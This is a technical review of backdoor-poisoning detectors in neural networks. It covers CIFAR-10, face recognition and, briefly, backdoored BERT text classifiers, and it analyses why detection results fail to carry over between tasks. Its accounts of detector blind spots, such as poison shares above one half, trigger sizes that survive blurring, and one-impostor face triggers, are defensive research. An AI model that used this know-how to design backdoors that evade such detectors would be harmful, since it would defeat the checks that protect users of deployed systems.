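The detectors differed most on the warp trigger. CCA-UD consistently scored close to 1, while Beatrix and Activation Clustering did well only when a large share of the samples was poisoned. SCAn did badly, as Guo and colleagues had expected from earlier work on sample-specific triggers. Cluster Impurity was also weak, because blurring doesn't undo a warp.

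The next table shows how SCAn, Beatrix and CCA-UD did at the thresholds that Guo and colleagues set using clean pictures. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over the three attacks and all shares. Each cell gives the fraction of poisoned pictures caught, then the false positive rate within the target class.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, three attacks | Faces, one trigger | Faces, three triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
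| SCAn | 77.5% / 0.1% | 80.0% / 10.0% | 66.7% / 0.1% |
| Beatrix | 67.1% / 7.8% | 96.1% / 5.3% | 99.8% / 6.4% |
| CCA-UD | 99.6% / 0.2% | 98.8% / 0.0% | 99.7% / 0.6% |

On CIFAR-10, CCA-UD caught far more poisoned samples than Beatrix while raising fewer false alarms, so a more lenient threshold can't explain the difference. SCAn had a false positive rate as low as CCA-UD's but missed more than a fifth of the poisoned samples.

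Guo and colleagues don't break these rates down by attack. This hardly matters for CCA-UD, because if each attack counts equally, an average of 99.6% means it caught at least 98.8% of the poisoned samples in every attack. But SCAn's average combines good results on the patch attacks with bad results on the warp attack, so it doesn't show how well SCAn did on either type.

The warp is the only trigger in these tests that Guo and colleagues call sample-specific, and even that label is disputed. The warp should also be relatively easy for CCA-UD to detect, since the network can learn to recognise one kind of distortion. The input-aware attack would have been a harder test, but they did not run it.

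### How source-specific was the source-specific patch?

Guo and colleagues write that only pictures from the source class can activate this backdoor, but they don't mention cover samples when they describe the attack. They probably didn't use any, since they do describe the extra, correctly labeled pictures they used for the warp. Without cover samples, Tang and colleagues' trigger worked on more than half of all traffic signs.

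Guo and colleagues' definition of a successful attack adds to the doubt. They count an attack as successful if its success rate exceeds 90% on test pictures from all classes except the target. On CIFAR-10, that means 9,000 pictures, of which 1,000 belong to the source class. A trigger that worked on every source-class picture and no others would score 11%, while one that passed 90% would be almost entirely source-agnostic. They may have counted only source-class pictures for this attack, as other researchers do, but they don't mention a separate rule.

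The detection results are mixed on whether the source-specific patch behaved like the ordinary one. Activation Clustering did about as well against both, with lowest AUCs of roughly 0.75 and 0.77, as one would expect if the two triggers behaved alike. But Beatrix fell to 0.75 against the source-specific patch and stayed close to 1 against the ordinary one, so the attacks differed in some way that affected detection. One certain difference, even without cover samples, is that all the poisoned pictures in the source-specific attack came from a single class. This might make them look more uniform inside the network, or more like the target class if the two classes are similar.

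In principle, this question is easy to settle. Anyone could retrain the networks with the code Guo and colleagues have published, paste the patch onto pictures from the other eight classes, and count how many are classified as the target class. If few are, CCA-UD has passed a real test against source-specific triggers. If most are, the source-specific test mainly repeats the one with the ordinary patch, and only theory supports the claim that CCA-UD can catch source-specific triggers.

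### The tests on faces

For the face task, Guo and colleagues took the 12 people with the most pictures in YouTube Faces, a collection of faces from online videos. Each person had more than 2,600 pictures, and the team used nine tenths of them for training. Each person is a class, so this is closed-set recognition.

For the trigger, the researchers enlarged the patch from the earlier tests to 30×30 pixels so that it covered about the same fraction of the picture. They again chose one class at random and poisoned it with wrongly labeled pictures. Poisoned pictures made up between 5% and 55% of that class.

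CCA-UD and Beatrix had almost perfect AUCs at every share. CCA-UD also flagged only 0.2% of the pictures in classes the attacker had not tampered with, compared with 5.3% for Beatrix and 8.6% for SCAn. The face task was best suited to testing for these false positives because clean face classes split into several clusters. But adding the features of those clusters to other people's faces rarely made the network misidentify those faces.

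SCAn and Activation Clustering failed when the poisoned share was 55% because both assume that the smaller of two groups is the poisoned one. The test used five shares, so missing all the poison at one of them lowers the average by 20 percentage points. SCAn's 80.0% average therefore depends heavily on the decision to include a share above one half. SCAn also did worse at the 5% share, which is a more serious weakness because an attacker would usually prefer to add as little poison as possible.

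Cluster Impurity did worst on average but still had some success. Its filter averages 5×5 blocks of pixels, too small to erase a 30×30 patch, but it damaged the patch enough to stop the backdoor from activating in some pictures.

Another test used three triggers at once. Each had its own pattern and position and caused faces to be misidentified as a different target person. CCA-UD, using the threshold from the earlier face test, caught 99.7% of the poisoned pictures, and Beatrix caught 99.8%. SCAn caught 66.7%, about what it would score if it found the poison in two of the target classes and missed it in the third. SCAn compares each class with the others, and a quarter of the classes in this test were poisoned.

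In the three-trigger test, every poisoned picture aimed at the same person carried the same patch, so the test did not cover sample-specific triggers, although pictures aimed at different people carried different patches. Guo and colleagues report no test on faces with a source-specific trigger, a warp or any other trigger that varies from picture to picture. Their results separately support the claims that CCA-UD can handle faces and that it can handle a warp on CIFAR-10. The claim that it can handle a varying trigger on faces is a prediction from these two results.

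### SCAn on MegaFace

Tang and colleagues tested source-specific triggers on faces. They used MegaFace, which has about 4 million training pictures of 647,608 people. They trained one clean network and four backdoored ones, each with a different trigger. For the backdoored networks, they poisoned the training set with mislabelled pictures (2% of the set) and cover samples (1%).

The triggers made the networks classify between 81.4% and 98.1% of source-class pictures as the target class. The networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within half a percentage point of the clean network's 71.4%. For all four triggers, SCAn's score for the target class was far above those of the clean classes. Classes for people pictured both as babies and as adults scored higher than other clean classes but still well below the targets, so SCAn avoided the false alarms that such variation within a class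 could cause.

The amount of poison makes the result harder to interpret. MegaFace has only about six pictures per person, while 2% of its training set is about 80,000 pictures. If all of these had gone into one target class, as in the attack on traffic signs, that class would have been almost entirely poison and thousands of times larger than any other. A defender could have found it by counting the pictures in each class. SCAn's test statistic adds up a contribution from every picture in a class, so it also tends to be larger for larger classes. Taking that many pictures from one source person would also have required using each picture thousands of times.

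Tang and colleagues don't explain how they distributed the poisoned images among the people in this dataset. They may have used many source people, or the percentages may not mean the same thing as on traffic signs. Either way, we learn little from the test about an attacker who adds a few pictures to one person's class, which would be the natural attack on a dataset like this.

The CIFAR-10 tests are easier to interpret than the face recognition tests. They used 320 networks trained with 1,000 mislabelled pictures and 1,500 cover samples from three classes. When each detector was set to catch 95% of the attacks, SCAn flagged no clean classes, while Activation Clustering flagged 21.1% of them and Neural Cleanse flagged 92.5%. Source-specific triggers have therefore been tested much more thoroughly on CIFAR-10 than on faces.

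### Sample-specific triggers on faces

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* tests the input-aware attack on 100 people from VGGFace, another collection of celebrity pictures. The attack made the network identify 98.5% of triggered faces as the target person. Even on faces, the triggers were largely specific to their own picture. When a face carried a trigger made for a different face, the network still identified 82.5% of people correctly, compared with 89.8% without any trigger.

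In the face recognition test, Beatrix gave the target person a much higher score than the other 99 people, and triggered faces mostly stood out from clean ones. The paper presents these results only as plots and does not compare Beatrix with other detectors. The CIFAR-10 results are more informative because they include a comparison. Beatrix detected 99.0% of incoming pictures that carried an input-aware trigger, while SCAn detected 28.6%. Beatrix also identified the target class in all ten backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, with about two false alarms.

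Beatrix did less well against the warp, catching 89.9% of warped CIFAR-10 pictures at a 5% false positive rate. Guo and colleagues also found that Beatrix detects the warp less reliably than a patch, although they used Beatrix to search a training set, not to check incoming pictures.

Li and colleagues tested their hidden-string attack on faces, but only against older defences. On faces, the attack's triggers mostly transfer from one picture to another. The Beatrix paper tested the attack only on ImageNet, because Li and colleagues had released their implementation only for that dataset. Beatrix caught 98.5% of the triggered ImageNet pictures.

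### Which combinations remain rare?

The table shows which detectors researchers have tested against each kind of trigger. A dash means that Guo and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, Li and colleagues and *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* report no test of that combination.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs and other objects | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-specific | SCAn, CCA-UD, UMD, BARBIE, SCR | SCAn on traffic signs and ILSVRC2012; BARBIE on ImageNette; SCR on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | SCAn on MegaFace |
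| Warp | CCA-UD, Beatrix | — | — |
| Input-aware | Beatrix, BARBIE | Beatrix on traffic signs and ImageNet | Beatrix on VGGFace |
| Hidden string | — | Beatrix and six older defences on ImageNet | six older defences on MS-Celeb-1M |
| Both source-specific and sample-specific | TED | TED on traffic signs | — |

On face recognition, researchers tested SCAn, Beatrix and CCA-UD against ordinary patch triggers. They also tested SCAn against source-specific triggers and Beatrix against input-aware ones, but they tested CCA-UD against neither. Any claim that one of these detectors catches both kinds on faces therefore relies on results from other images. For SCAn, those results are discouraging, because it did badly on CIFAR-10 against triggers that vary by image.

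BARBIE, published in 2025, and SCR, published in 2026, were both tested against source-specific triggers on CIFAR-10 and larger object datasets. TED was tested on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs against SSDT, an attack in which each trigger works only on its own picture and only in the source class. A similar attack on face recognition would make one person's picture pass for someone else's, using a pattern that wouldn't work for anyone else, which is close to what an attacker would want.

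The warp also lacks a proper test on faces, since the classes in Nguyen and Tran's test on celebrity photographs weren't people.

A source-specific trigger on faces would be an especially useful test of CCA-UD, because the result might depend on the number of people in the dataset. On faces, CCA-UD flags a cluster only if its features make the network misclassify at least 5% of the clean pictures of other people. If the trigger's features caused errors only on the source person's faces, CCA-UD would catch the attack among 12 people but miss it among more than 21, assuming equal numbers of pictures per person. A test on 100 people, with cover samples, would show whether the features also cause errors on anyone else's face.

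## Why can a detection result fail to carry over to another task?

Moving a detector from CIFAR-10 to another task can increase the number of classes and change the fraction of poisoned images in the target class, the network, and the image size, all at once. Any of these changes can make a good detector useless, and researchers have rarely varied them one at a time.

### The number of classes

Tang and colleagues planted source-specific triggers in networks of the same basic design for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic signs. The table gives the false positive rates of two detectors at thresholds that catch 95% or 99.5% of the attacks.

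| Detector | CIFAR-10, 95% caught | GTSRB, 95% caught | CIFAR-10, 99.5% caught | GTSRB, 99.5% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 21.6% | 75.4% | 95.7% | 96.9% |
| STRIP, told the source class | 11.3% | 54.2% | 74.6% | 71.6% |
| Activation Clustering | 21.1% | 77.5% | 47.8% | 90.6% |

Tang and colleagues attribute STRIP's worse result on GTSRB to the number of classes. STRIP computes the entropy of the network's prediction for each blended picture, −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the predicted probability of class *i*. The entropy is low when the network is confident, and STRIP flags pictures whose average entropy is unusually low.

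Most blends weaken the source-class features that a source-specific trigger needs, but a blend with another source-class picture keeps more of them. Out of 100 random blends, about ten would involve the source class on CIFAR-10 and only two or three on GTSRB. The average entropy of a triggered picture therefore drops less on GTSRB, so the picture is harder to tell from a clean one.

The second row of the table tests this explanation. When STRIP blends only with pictures from the source class, the number of classes no longer affects the mixture, so the gap between the datasets should mostly close, but it shrank only from 54 to 43 percentage points. Something else must account for most of the gap, perhaps that many traffic signs differ only in small details, which blending easily destroys.

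The gap also depends on how many attacks the defender is willing to miss. At the threshold that catches 99.5% of attacks, ordinary STRIP flags nearly every clean image on both datasets.

The number of classes should affect STRIP less with other kinds of trigger. An input-aware trigger, which a generator makes for one picture, tends to fail when that picture is blended with another, whatever the other picture shows. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, STRIP caught 23.0% of pictures with such triggers on GTSRB and 20.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.7% and 87.8% of pictures with fixed patches. These figures fit the explanation, but STRIP caught so few pictures with input-aware triggers that there was little room for a difference between the datasets.

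The number of classes can also change a detector's score even when the detector works about equally well on both tasks. The Beatrix paper tested SCAn on 43 GTSRB networks and ten CIFAR-10 networks with input-aware triggers, each with one target class. SCAn found 19 of the 43 targets on GTSRB and four of the ten on CIFAR-10. The reported precision implies that it also flagged 41 of 1,806 clean classes on GTSRB (2.3%) and three of 90 on CIFAR-10 (3.3%). SCAn therefore did slightly better on GTSRB's traffic signs, both in finding targets and in avoiding false alarms.

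Yet its F1 score was 36.9% on GTSRB and 47.1% on CIFAR-10. The F1 score combines the fraction of targets found with the fraction of flagged classes that are targets. GTSRB has 42 clean classes for each target and CIFAR-10 has nine, so the same false positive rate produces far more false alarms per target on GTSRB. Readers comparing the two datasets may mistake the resulting lower F1 score for a change in the detector.

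### The same poisoning rate, a different poison share

Papers often report the poisoning rate over the whole training set, but results for detectors that analyze the samples within one class depend more on what fraction of the target class is poisoned.

Suppose a training set has *N* pictures in *K* classes of equal size. The attacker takes pictures from other classes, adds the trigger and relabels them as the target class. At a poisoning rate of γ, the target class gains γ*N* poisoned pictures, in addition to the *N*/*K* pictures that belong there. The poison share is therefore

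γ*N* / (γ*N* + *N*/*K*) = γ*K* / (1 + γ*K*).

| Classes | Share at a rate of 0.1% | Share at 1% | Share at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The share exceeds one half when γ is greater than 1/*K*. The formula is approximate if the attacker adds extra copies instead of relabelling existing pictures. It doesn't apply to clean-label attacks, where the poisoned pictures already belong to the target class, so the share is γ*K*.

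On handwritten digits, Guo and colleagues found that Activation Clustering worked well when the poisoned share was between 0.2 and 0.3 but not when it was below 0.1. Above 0.5, the AUCs of both Activation Clustering and SCAn fell to zero, which is worse than guessing, because the detectors flagged the clean minority as poisoned.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, Activation Clustering would therefore have trouble with 10 classes because the target class contains too little poison, and with 1,000 classes because it contains too much. An experimenter who keeps the rate at 1% for consistency is running very different attacks on the two tasks.

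SCAn fails when more than half the pictures are poisoned because of how Guo and colleagues had it pick out the poisoned ones. When Tang and colleagues use SCAn on incoming pictures, they instead treat the group with fewer known clean pictures as the poisoned one. That rule should still work when most of the pictures are poisoned.

SCAn can also find the target class without identifying which group is poisoned. On ILSVRC2012, a dataset of general objects with about 1,280 training pictures per class, Tang and colleagues mislabelled 2% of the training set, about 25,600 pictures. SCAn gave the target class a score far above those of the clean classes, even though poisoned pictures made up about 95% of that class if they all had the same target. But an attacker who wanted poisoned pictures to make up only 10% of the target class would need about 142 of them, or 0.011% of the training set. The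 result at 2% is little evidence that SCAn would detect that attack.

In the 2026 comparison, two recent detectors, FLARE and PSBD, caught most source-specific poison on CIFAR-10 and almost none on CIFAR-100. Too little poison in the target class is an unlikely reason for the failure on CIFAR-100. The poisoning rate was lower there, at 0.5% compared with 2% on CIFAR-10, but if all the poison had one target class, the formula gives a poisoned share of that class of about 0.33 on CIFAR-100 and 0.17 on CIFAR-10.

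Tang and colleagues' comparison of GTSRB and CIFAR-10 has the same complication. On GTSRB, the 800 mislabelled pictures joined classes that averaged 912, so they made up about 0.47 of the class on average, compared with 0.17 on CIFAR-10. The numbers of cover samples also differed.

This could explain part of Activation Clustering's drop between the datasets, although probably not through the size rule. Tang and colleagues judged each class by how cleanly its two clusters separated, while Guo and colleagues judged it by the clusters' relative sizes. Two papers' results for "Activation Clustering" can therefore depend on the poison share in different ways.

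### Feature length

Guo and colleagues attribute Beatrix's near-random result on clothes to the network's feature vectors, which had 9,216 entries.

Beatrix's suspicion score averages over products of pairs of features. With *n* features there are *n*(*n* + 1)/2 products, counting each feature's product with itself. The digit network's 128 features give 8,256 products, and 9,216 features give about 42 million.

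If a trigger strongly disturbs ten features, about 15% of the products in the digit network involve at least one of them. With 9,216 features, only 0.2% do, so the disturbance nearly disappears in the average. A longer feature vector could therefore cause the problem, but a trigger might also disturb more features in a longer vector, which would reduce this dilution.

How the experimenter arranges the features may also matter. In AlexNet, the network used on clothes, the 9,216 values come from 256 channels with 36 positions each. Beatrix as originally described multiplies whole channels, which would give only 32,896 products. If Guo and colleagues first flattened the channels into one long vector, keeping the channels whole might have avoided much of the trouble.

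The clothing test also differed from the traffic-sign test because its trigger was a strong brightness ramp and its labels were correct. Beatrix had worked against a weaker ramp on digits, and separately against a patch with correct labels, so neither change alone seems enough to explain the failure. Guo and colleagues did not run the clothing attack on a network with short feature vectors, or test Beatrix on AlexNet with another dataset. Either test would help to separate the causes.

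### The network and the layer

Researchers usually choose a network to suit the dataset, so a new task tends to bring a new network. *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where detection of a patch trigger did carry over, but only at the right layer.

Their detector, CEPA, checks a trained network using a few clean pictures. For each possible target class *t*, it searches for a small change δₓ to each picture *x* that makes the network predict *t*. It also requires these changes to have nearly the same effect inside the network. It does this by minimising the average of

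−log *pₜ*(*x* + δₓ) + λ‖*f*(*x* + δₓ) − *f*(*x*) − *μ*‖²,

where *pₜ* is the probability of class *t*, *f* gives the representation at a chosen layer, *μ* is the shared shift in that representation, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The changes to the pixels may differ from picture to picture, which lets CEPA look for a warp as well as a patch. A class is suspicious if *μ* is unusually large, or if the individual shifts lie unusually close to it.

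On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the size of *μ* at layer 5 gave the patch's target class an anomaly score of 27.47, well above the usual threshold of 2. On CIFAR-100 with a VGG-16 network, the score at layer 5 was 28.44. At layer 10 of the same network it was 0.52, so a defender who checked only that layer would have missed the backdoor.

The best layer can also depend on the trigger. On the CIFAR-10 network, CEPA scored a faint chessboard pattern at 7.48 using layer 5 but 0.23 using layer 13, where it still detected the patch.

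Li, Wang and colleagues explain that layers too close to the input haven't formed a suitable representation of the trigger, while layers too close to the output mostly reflect the predicted class. They suggest checking several layers and using the most extreme result. This makes the choice of layer automatic, but it also gives a clean network more chances to be flagged. Their clean CIFAR-10 network scored 2.02 on one of the two measures at layer 13, just over the threshold.

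CCA-UD appears less sensitive to the choice of layer, since Guo and colleagues got similar results at every layer they tried. But it assumes that features are never negative. This holds after the ReLU step common in convolutional networks, which replaces negative values with zero. To test whether the results carry over to a network without such a step, researchers would first have to change the method.

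### When the detector becomes too slow

CEPA took about two hours for CIFAR-10 and about 40 hours for CIFAR-100 on the same graphics processor. Training the CIFAR-10 network took only 20 minutes.

Most of the increase comes from the larger number of classes. CEPA ran ten times as many searches on CIFAR-100, and each used 198 pictures instead of 90. Multiplying two hours by both factors gives 44 hours, close to the measured time even though the network had changed. With 1,000 classes and only one clean picture from each, the same calculation gives about 2,200 hours, or three months. Li, Wang and colleagues call the method scalable, but a defender with a large face dataset would need a much faster version.

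SCAn needs much more computation when feature vectors are long. For vectors with 9,216 entries, its covariance matrix has about 85 million entries, which helps explain why Guo and colleagues stopped running it after a week in the clothing test. SCAn is also slow when it checks pictures one at a time, because it has to update its model for each one. In the Beatrix paper's timing test on GTSRB, it took 13.58 seconds per picture, compared with 0.04 seconds for STRIP and about 35 millionths of a second for Beatrix.

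### Variation within classes

SCAn's assumption that every class varies in the same way suits traffic signs better than the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

In the Beatrix paper's tests, SCAn caught 83.3% of triggered pictures on GTSRB but only 28.6% on CIFAR-10 when it checked incoming pictures. The comparison is fairly clean because both tests used 32×32 pictures, the same type of network and the same input-aware attack. GTSRB has more classes than CIFAR-10, so having more classes evidently does not always make detection harder.

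The difference in variation is only one plausible cause. The number of classes may also matter, because SCAn compares each class with the median class, and a median over 43 classes is steadier than one over ten. When SCAn judged whole classes instead of single pictures, it did almost equally badly on both datasets. If unequal variation were the main problem, one might expect a gap between the datasets there too.

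Variation affects other detectors differently. A varied class can cause Activation Clustering to give wrong results even if every class varies in the same way, while CCA-UD performed well on the varied classes in the face recognition test.

### Thresholds set on clean pictures

A detector may rank poisoned pictures above clean ones on a new task and still fail because its threshold is wrong. Guo and colleagues set the thresholds of all five detectors using clean pictures, aiming to flag about 5% of them.

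The thresholds for SCAn, Beatrix and CCA-UD generally worked on the poisoned datasets too. Those for Activation Clustering and Cluster Impurity often produced false positive rates well below 5%, sometimes zero, and the detectors missed much of the poisoned data. Guo and colleagues found no single threshold for either of these two detectors that worked at every poisoning rate.

Activation Clustering splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one if it holds less than a fraction θ of the class. Clean classes tend to split in half, so suppose the defender sets θ at 0.3 based on clean data. If the clusters separate poisoned from clean samples perfectly, the detector catches all the poison when it makes up 20% of a class but none when it makes up 40%, because the smaller cluster is then too large to flag.

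A detector can have a nearly perfect AUC on two datasets and still need a different threshold for each, because AUC is calculated across all possible thresholds. At a fixed poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the target class rises with the number of classes. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned and the classes are otherwise equal in size, the share reaches 0.4 with about 67 classes. A threshold that worked for an attack on CIFAR-10 could therefore fail on a dataset with more classes, even if the clustering still worked.

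Resetting the threshold for each task helps the other three detectors. Guo and colleagues' procedure gave SCAn a threshold of 9.74 on CIFAR-10 and 8.46 on faces, both higher than the fixed 7.39 that Tang and colleagues recommended. Keeping 7.39 would probably have caused more false alarms. Even with a reset threshold, though, CCA-UD flagged about 8% of pictures in clean traffic-sign classes instead of the intended 5%.

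### The size of the trigger

Guo and colleagues enlarged their patch for the face pictures so that it covered the same share of each picture. At the original 3×3 pixels, it would have covered less than 0.01% of the picture, and the network might not have learned the backdoor.

But a trigger that keeps the same size relative to the image covers more pixels in a larger image, and some detectors depend on its size in pixels. Cluster Impurity blurs images with a filter that covers 5×5 pixels. On traffic signs, the trigger was a wave that repeated six times across 28 pixels, or about once every 4.7 pixels. Averaging over five pixels removes about 93% of such a wave, and Cluster Impurity had an AUC of 0.958 on this task.

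On a picture 315 pixels wide, a wave that repeated six times would have a period of more than 52 pixels, and the same filter would remove only about 1% of it. The trigger would look the same to a person, but Cluster Impurity would probably miss it. A larger filter might help, although it would also blur more of the face.

The trigger's position also affects how hard it is to detect. Tang and colleagues varied a source-specific patch on GTSRB and found that a small one in the middle of the picture mixed the representations of poisoned and clean pictures most thoroughly. The hardest version for SCAn was a 2×2 square in the centre, which it still detected. A test that always puts the patch in a corner doesn't cover this harder case.

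### Why faces can be an easier test of sample-specific triggers

A face dataset can be an easier test than an object dataset for detecting a sample-specific trigger, even though its pictures are larger and its classes more varied. The hidden-string attack gives every picture its own noise, but noise made for one face works on nearly any other face, while noise made for one object usually fails on another.

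A detector that caught this attack on faces might be relying on a shared trigger, so its success would not show that it could catch the same attack on objects.

How well triggers transfer between faces depends on the attack. The Beatrix paper measured how accurately networks with an input-aware backdoor classify pictures that carry a trigger made for another picture. Compared with clean pictures, accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points on faces, 5.3 on CIFAR-10, 3.1 on GTSRB and 2.2 on ImageNet. Even on faces, most triggers failed when moved to another picture, so a face test of the input-aware attack is still mostly a test of sample-specific triggers. For other attacks, an experimenter would first need to swap triggers between faces to find out what kind of trigger the detector is being tested on.

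### Larger datasets and newer networks

Some recent results have carried over to larger datasets. SCR detected source-specific poison on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as reliably as on CIFAR-10, and BARBIE still detected most source-specific backdoors on ImageNette's larger images.

Beatrix still worked under a larger change in how the network learns. The Beatrix paper reports tests on BadEncoder, an attack on image encoders, which turn pictures into feature vectors without assigning them to classes. Developers then build classifiers on top of these encoders. At a false positive rate of 1%, Beatrix caught 99.8% of triggered pictures with an encoder trained on ImageNet and 100% with CLIP, an encoder from OpenAI. Both tests used traffic signs and a single target class, so they don't show how well Beatrix would work on other tasks.

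Vision transformers differ even more from the networks in most of these tests. They split an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to relate the patches. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each in its own way. Guo and colleagues left testing whether CCA-UD works on vision transformers to future work.

*DetectViT* (2026) proposes a detector designed for vision transformers, which looks for discrepancies between attention heads. Ordinary convolutional networks have no attention heads, so the method can't be run on the networks that Tang and colleagues or Guo and colleagues used. Even if it works very well on transformers, that wouldn't show whether the older detectors fail on them.

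### Speech and text

The Beatrix paper tested its detector on speech as well as images. The speech task was to recognise ten spoken words, and the trigger was a 0.05-second burst of noise in a one-second recording. Beatrix identified the target class, but at a false positive rate of 5% it caught only 77.5% of the triggered recordings.

For text, the researchers used BERT, a transformer trained on language, to classify comments as toxic or harmless. One attack replaced a few letters with near-identical characters. The other used a language model to write an extra sentence that depended on the comment, like a sample-specific trigger for text. Beatrix caught 89.8% of the first kind and 75.2% of the second, again at a false positive rate of 5%.

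These rates are well above chance, so the unusual feature correlations that Beatrix detects aren't limited to images or convolutional networks. But Beatrix missed about a quarter of the attacks with generated sentences, while it caught 99.0% of images with input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10. The data, the network and the attack all changed between these tests, so the lower rate can't be attributed to text alone.

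The toxic-comment task also has only two classes. Beatrix and SCAn find a target class by checking whether it stands out from a majority of clean classes, which a two-class task doesn't have. The researchers therefore tested only whether Beatrix could flag individual comments. Many practical tasks have a yes-or-no answer, so these detectors can't find a target class in them the way they do on CIFAR-10.

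## Do results on face classification apply to deployed face recognition?

Researchers have rarely checked whether they do. In the face tests described so far, the network classified each face as one of a fixed list of people, all of whom appeared in its training set. A border gate has to recognise travellers who were not in its network's training set, so it compares faces instead of classifying them.

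### How a deployed system compares faces

Face recognition researchers call the feature vector of a face its embedding. Write *e*(*x*) for the embedding of picture *x*, and *r_v* for the stored reference picture of person *v*. The system accepts *x* as a picture of *v* if

*d*(*e*(*x*), *e*(*r_v*)) < *τ*,

where *d* is a distance and *τ* is a threshold.

*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification Tasks* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a backdoored network that treats two pictures as the same person when the distance between them is below 0.25. A picture of Bruce Lee lies 0.09 from another picture of Lee and 1.32 from one of Rowan Atkinson. When a checkerboard pattern is added to the first picture, its distance from Atkinson's picture falls to 0.19, so the system accepts Lee as Atkinson. Its distance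 from the other picture of Lee rises to 0.87, so the system no longer recognises Lee as himself.

### What a detector has to do without

Before deployment, developers usually remove the network's final layer, which assigns faces to the people in the training set. A developer who still has that layer and the training set can run a training-set detector such as SCAn or CCA-UD, but a customer who buys the finished network has neither the layer nor the training set.

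Without the final layer, several detectors can't run as designed. STRIP and CCA-UD, for example, rely on the network's class predictions. A defender could use the distances to enrolled people instead, but would need new thresholds, and the published error rates would no longer apply.

Deployed face recognition also has no fixed list of classes. The nearest substitute is the gallery of enrolled people, which changes whenever somebody joins or leaves. The target class becomes a region of the embedding space around one person, the victim. For each enrolled person, a defender could search for a pattern that moves other people's embeddings towards that person's, as Neural Cleanse does for classes. This would find the backdoor only if the victim is enrolled.

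If the trigger works for only one impostor, the defender would have to search every pair of people, and a gallery of 10,000 has almost 100 million ordered pairs. For the same reason, Unnervik and colleagues consider FeatureRE impractical for such triggers beyond a few thousand classes.

Clean pictures of each person are also scarce. Beatrix and TED rely on clean pictures from every class, but a phone may store only one reference picture of its owner. Pictures of strangers are easy to collect, so a detector that needs only unlabelled faces has an advantage.

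### Triggers that work for one impostor

A source-specific trigger in this setting lets one person, the impostor *s*, pass as the victim *v*. For pictures of *s*, with *A*(*x*) again meaning picture *x* with the trigger,

*d*(*e*(*A*(*x*)), *e*(*r_v*)) < *τ*.

A triggered picture of anybody else should stay close to that person's own reference picture. Unnervik and colleagues call this a one-to-one attack, and they call a source-agnostic attack all-to-one.

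The condition is harder to meet than in a classifier, because "anybody else" includes people outside the training set. The attacker can make cover samples only from people in the training set, and must hope that the trigger also fails for strangers. It might well work for a stranger who looks like the impostor.

The definition of a sample-specific trigger is the same for deployed face recognition as for face classification, since it concerns only how the attacker edits the picture. But an attacker at a border gate can't compute noise for a photograph that the camera hasn't taken yet. A smile is a more practical trigger, because it looks different on every face and needs no computation.

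### Do the attacks themselves carry over?

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that the usual closed-set attacks work in simple classification but perform poorly in open-set recognition. They propose a new training objective that helps an open-set network learn a backdoor. A detector that catches the closed-set attacks may therefore have been tested on backdoors that a real attacker would not use.

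Open-set networks are still vulnerable. In *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in networks trained with large-margin losses, which push the embeddings of different people apart. They also attacked the network that finds the face before another network computes the embedding. Across 20 system configurations and 15 attack cases, they showed that one backdoor could be enough to bypass the whole system. A defender who inspects only the embedding network could miss a backdoor in the network that finds the face.

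*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) doubts that attackers can poison the training data of real systems, because they often don't know which system they are attacking. This objection is reasonable for an attack on one particular building's system, but it applies less to an attacker who publishes a backdoored network and waits for somebody to install it, one of the routes that Unnervik and colleagues consider.

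### Checking whether two networks agree

Unnervik and colleagues designed their detector, model pairing, for open-set recognition. It runs each input image through two networks and checks whether their outputs agree.

Two networks represent the same face by different vectors, so the method first translates one embedding, *e_p*, into the space of the other network:

*e_t* = *W e_p* + *c*.

The defender fits the matrix *W* and the vector *c* on clean faces, so that *e_t* points in nearly the same direction as the other network's embedding of the same picture, *e_r*. This took about 13,000 pictures, without names. The score is the cosine similarity

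(*e_t* · *e_r*) / (‖*e_t*‖ ‖*e_r*‖),

which equals 1 when the directions match. If Lee's checkerboard activates a backdoor in one network, that network produces an embedding like Atkinson's while the other still produces one like Lee's. The score falls, and the detector flags the picture.

The method needs no list of classes and no access to the networks' weights. Either network may have a backdoor, but the method doesn't identify which one does.

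Unnervik and colleagues trained 23 FaceNet networks with a large checkerboard trigger and six with a small square. They paired these with clean FaceNets, with each other, and with InsightFace, a ready-made network trained on different data. The table gives the results at three thresholds. The middle column averages ten combinations of trigger and networks.

| Clean pictures flagged | Triggered pictures missed, at least one network backdoored | Triggered pictures flagged, both networks clean |
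|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59% | 0% |
| 1% | 22% | 0% to 4% |
| 5% | 4% | 13% to 31% |

At a gate with 10,000 travellers a day, the middle setting would stop about 100 innocent people daily and still miss more than a fifth of the attacks.

Detection depended heavily on the choice of partner network. At that setting, with the checkerboard trigger, a backdoored FaceNet paired with a clean FaceNet missed 0.6% or 1.5% of triggered pictures, depending on which embedding the method translated. Pairing it with InsightFace raised the miss rate to 37% or 49%. Similar networks probably agree more closely on clean faces, which makes a disagreement easier to see. But networks from the same source are also more likely to share a backdoor, and two networks with the same backdoor would agree on the wrong person. An attacker might be able to compromise both networks by poisoning a public dataset that both developers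 use, although Unnervik and colleagues expect compromising both to be hard.

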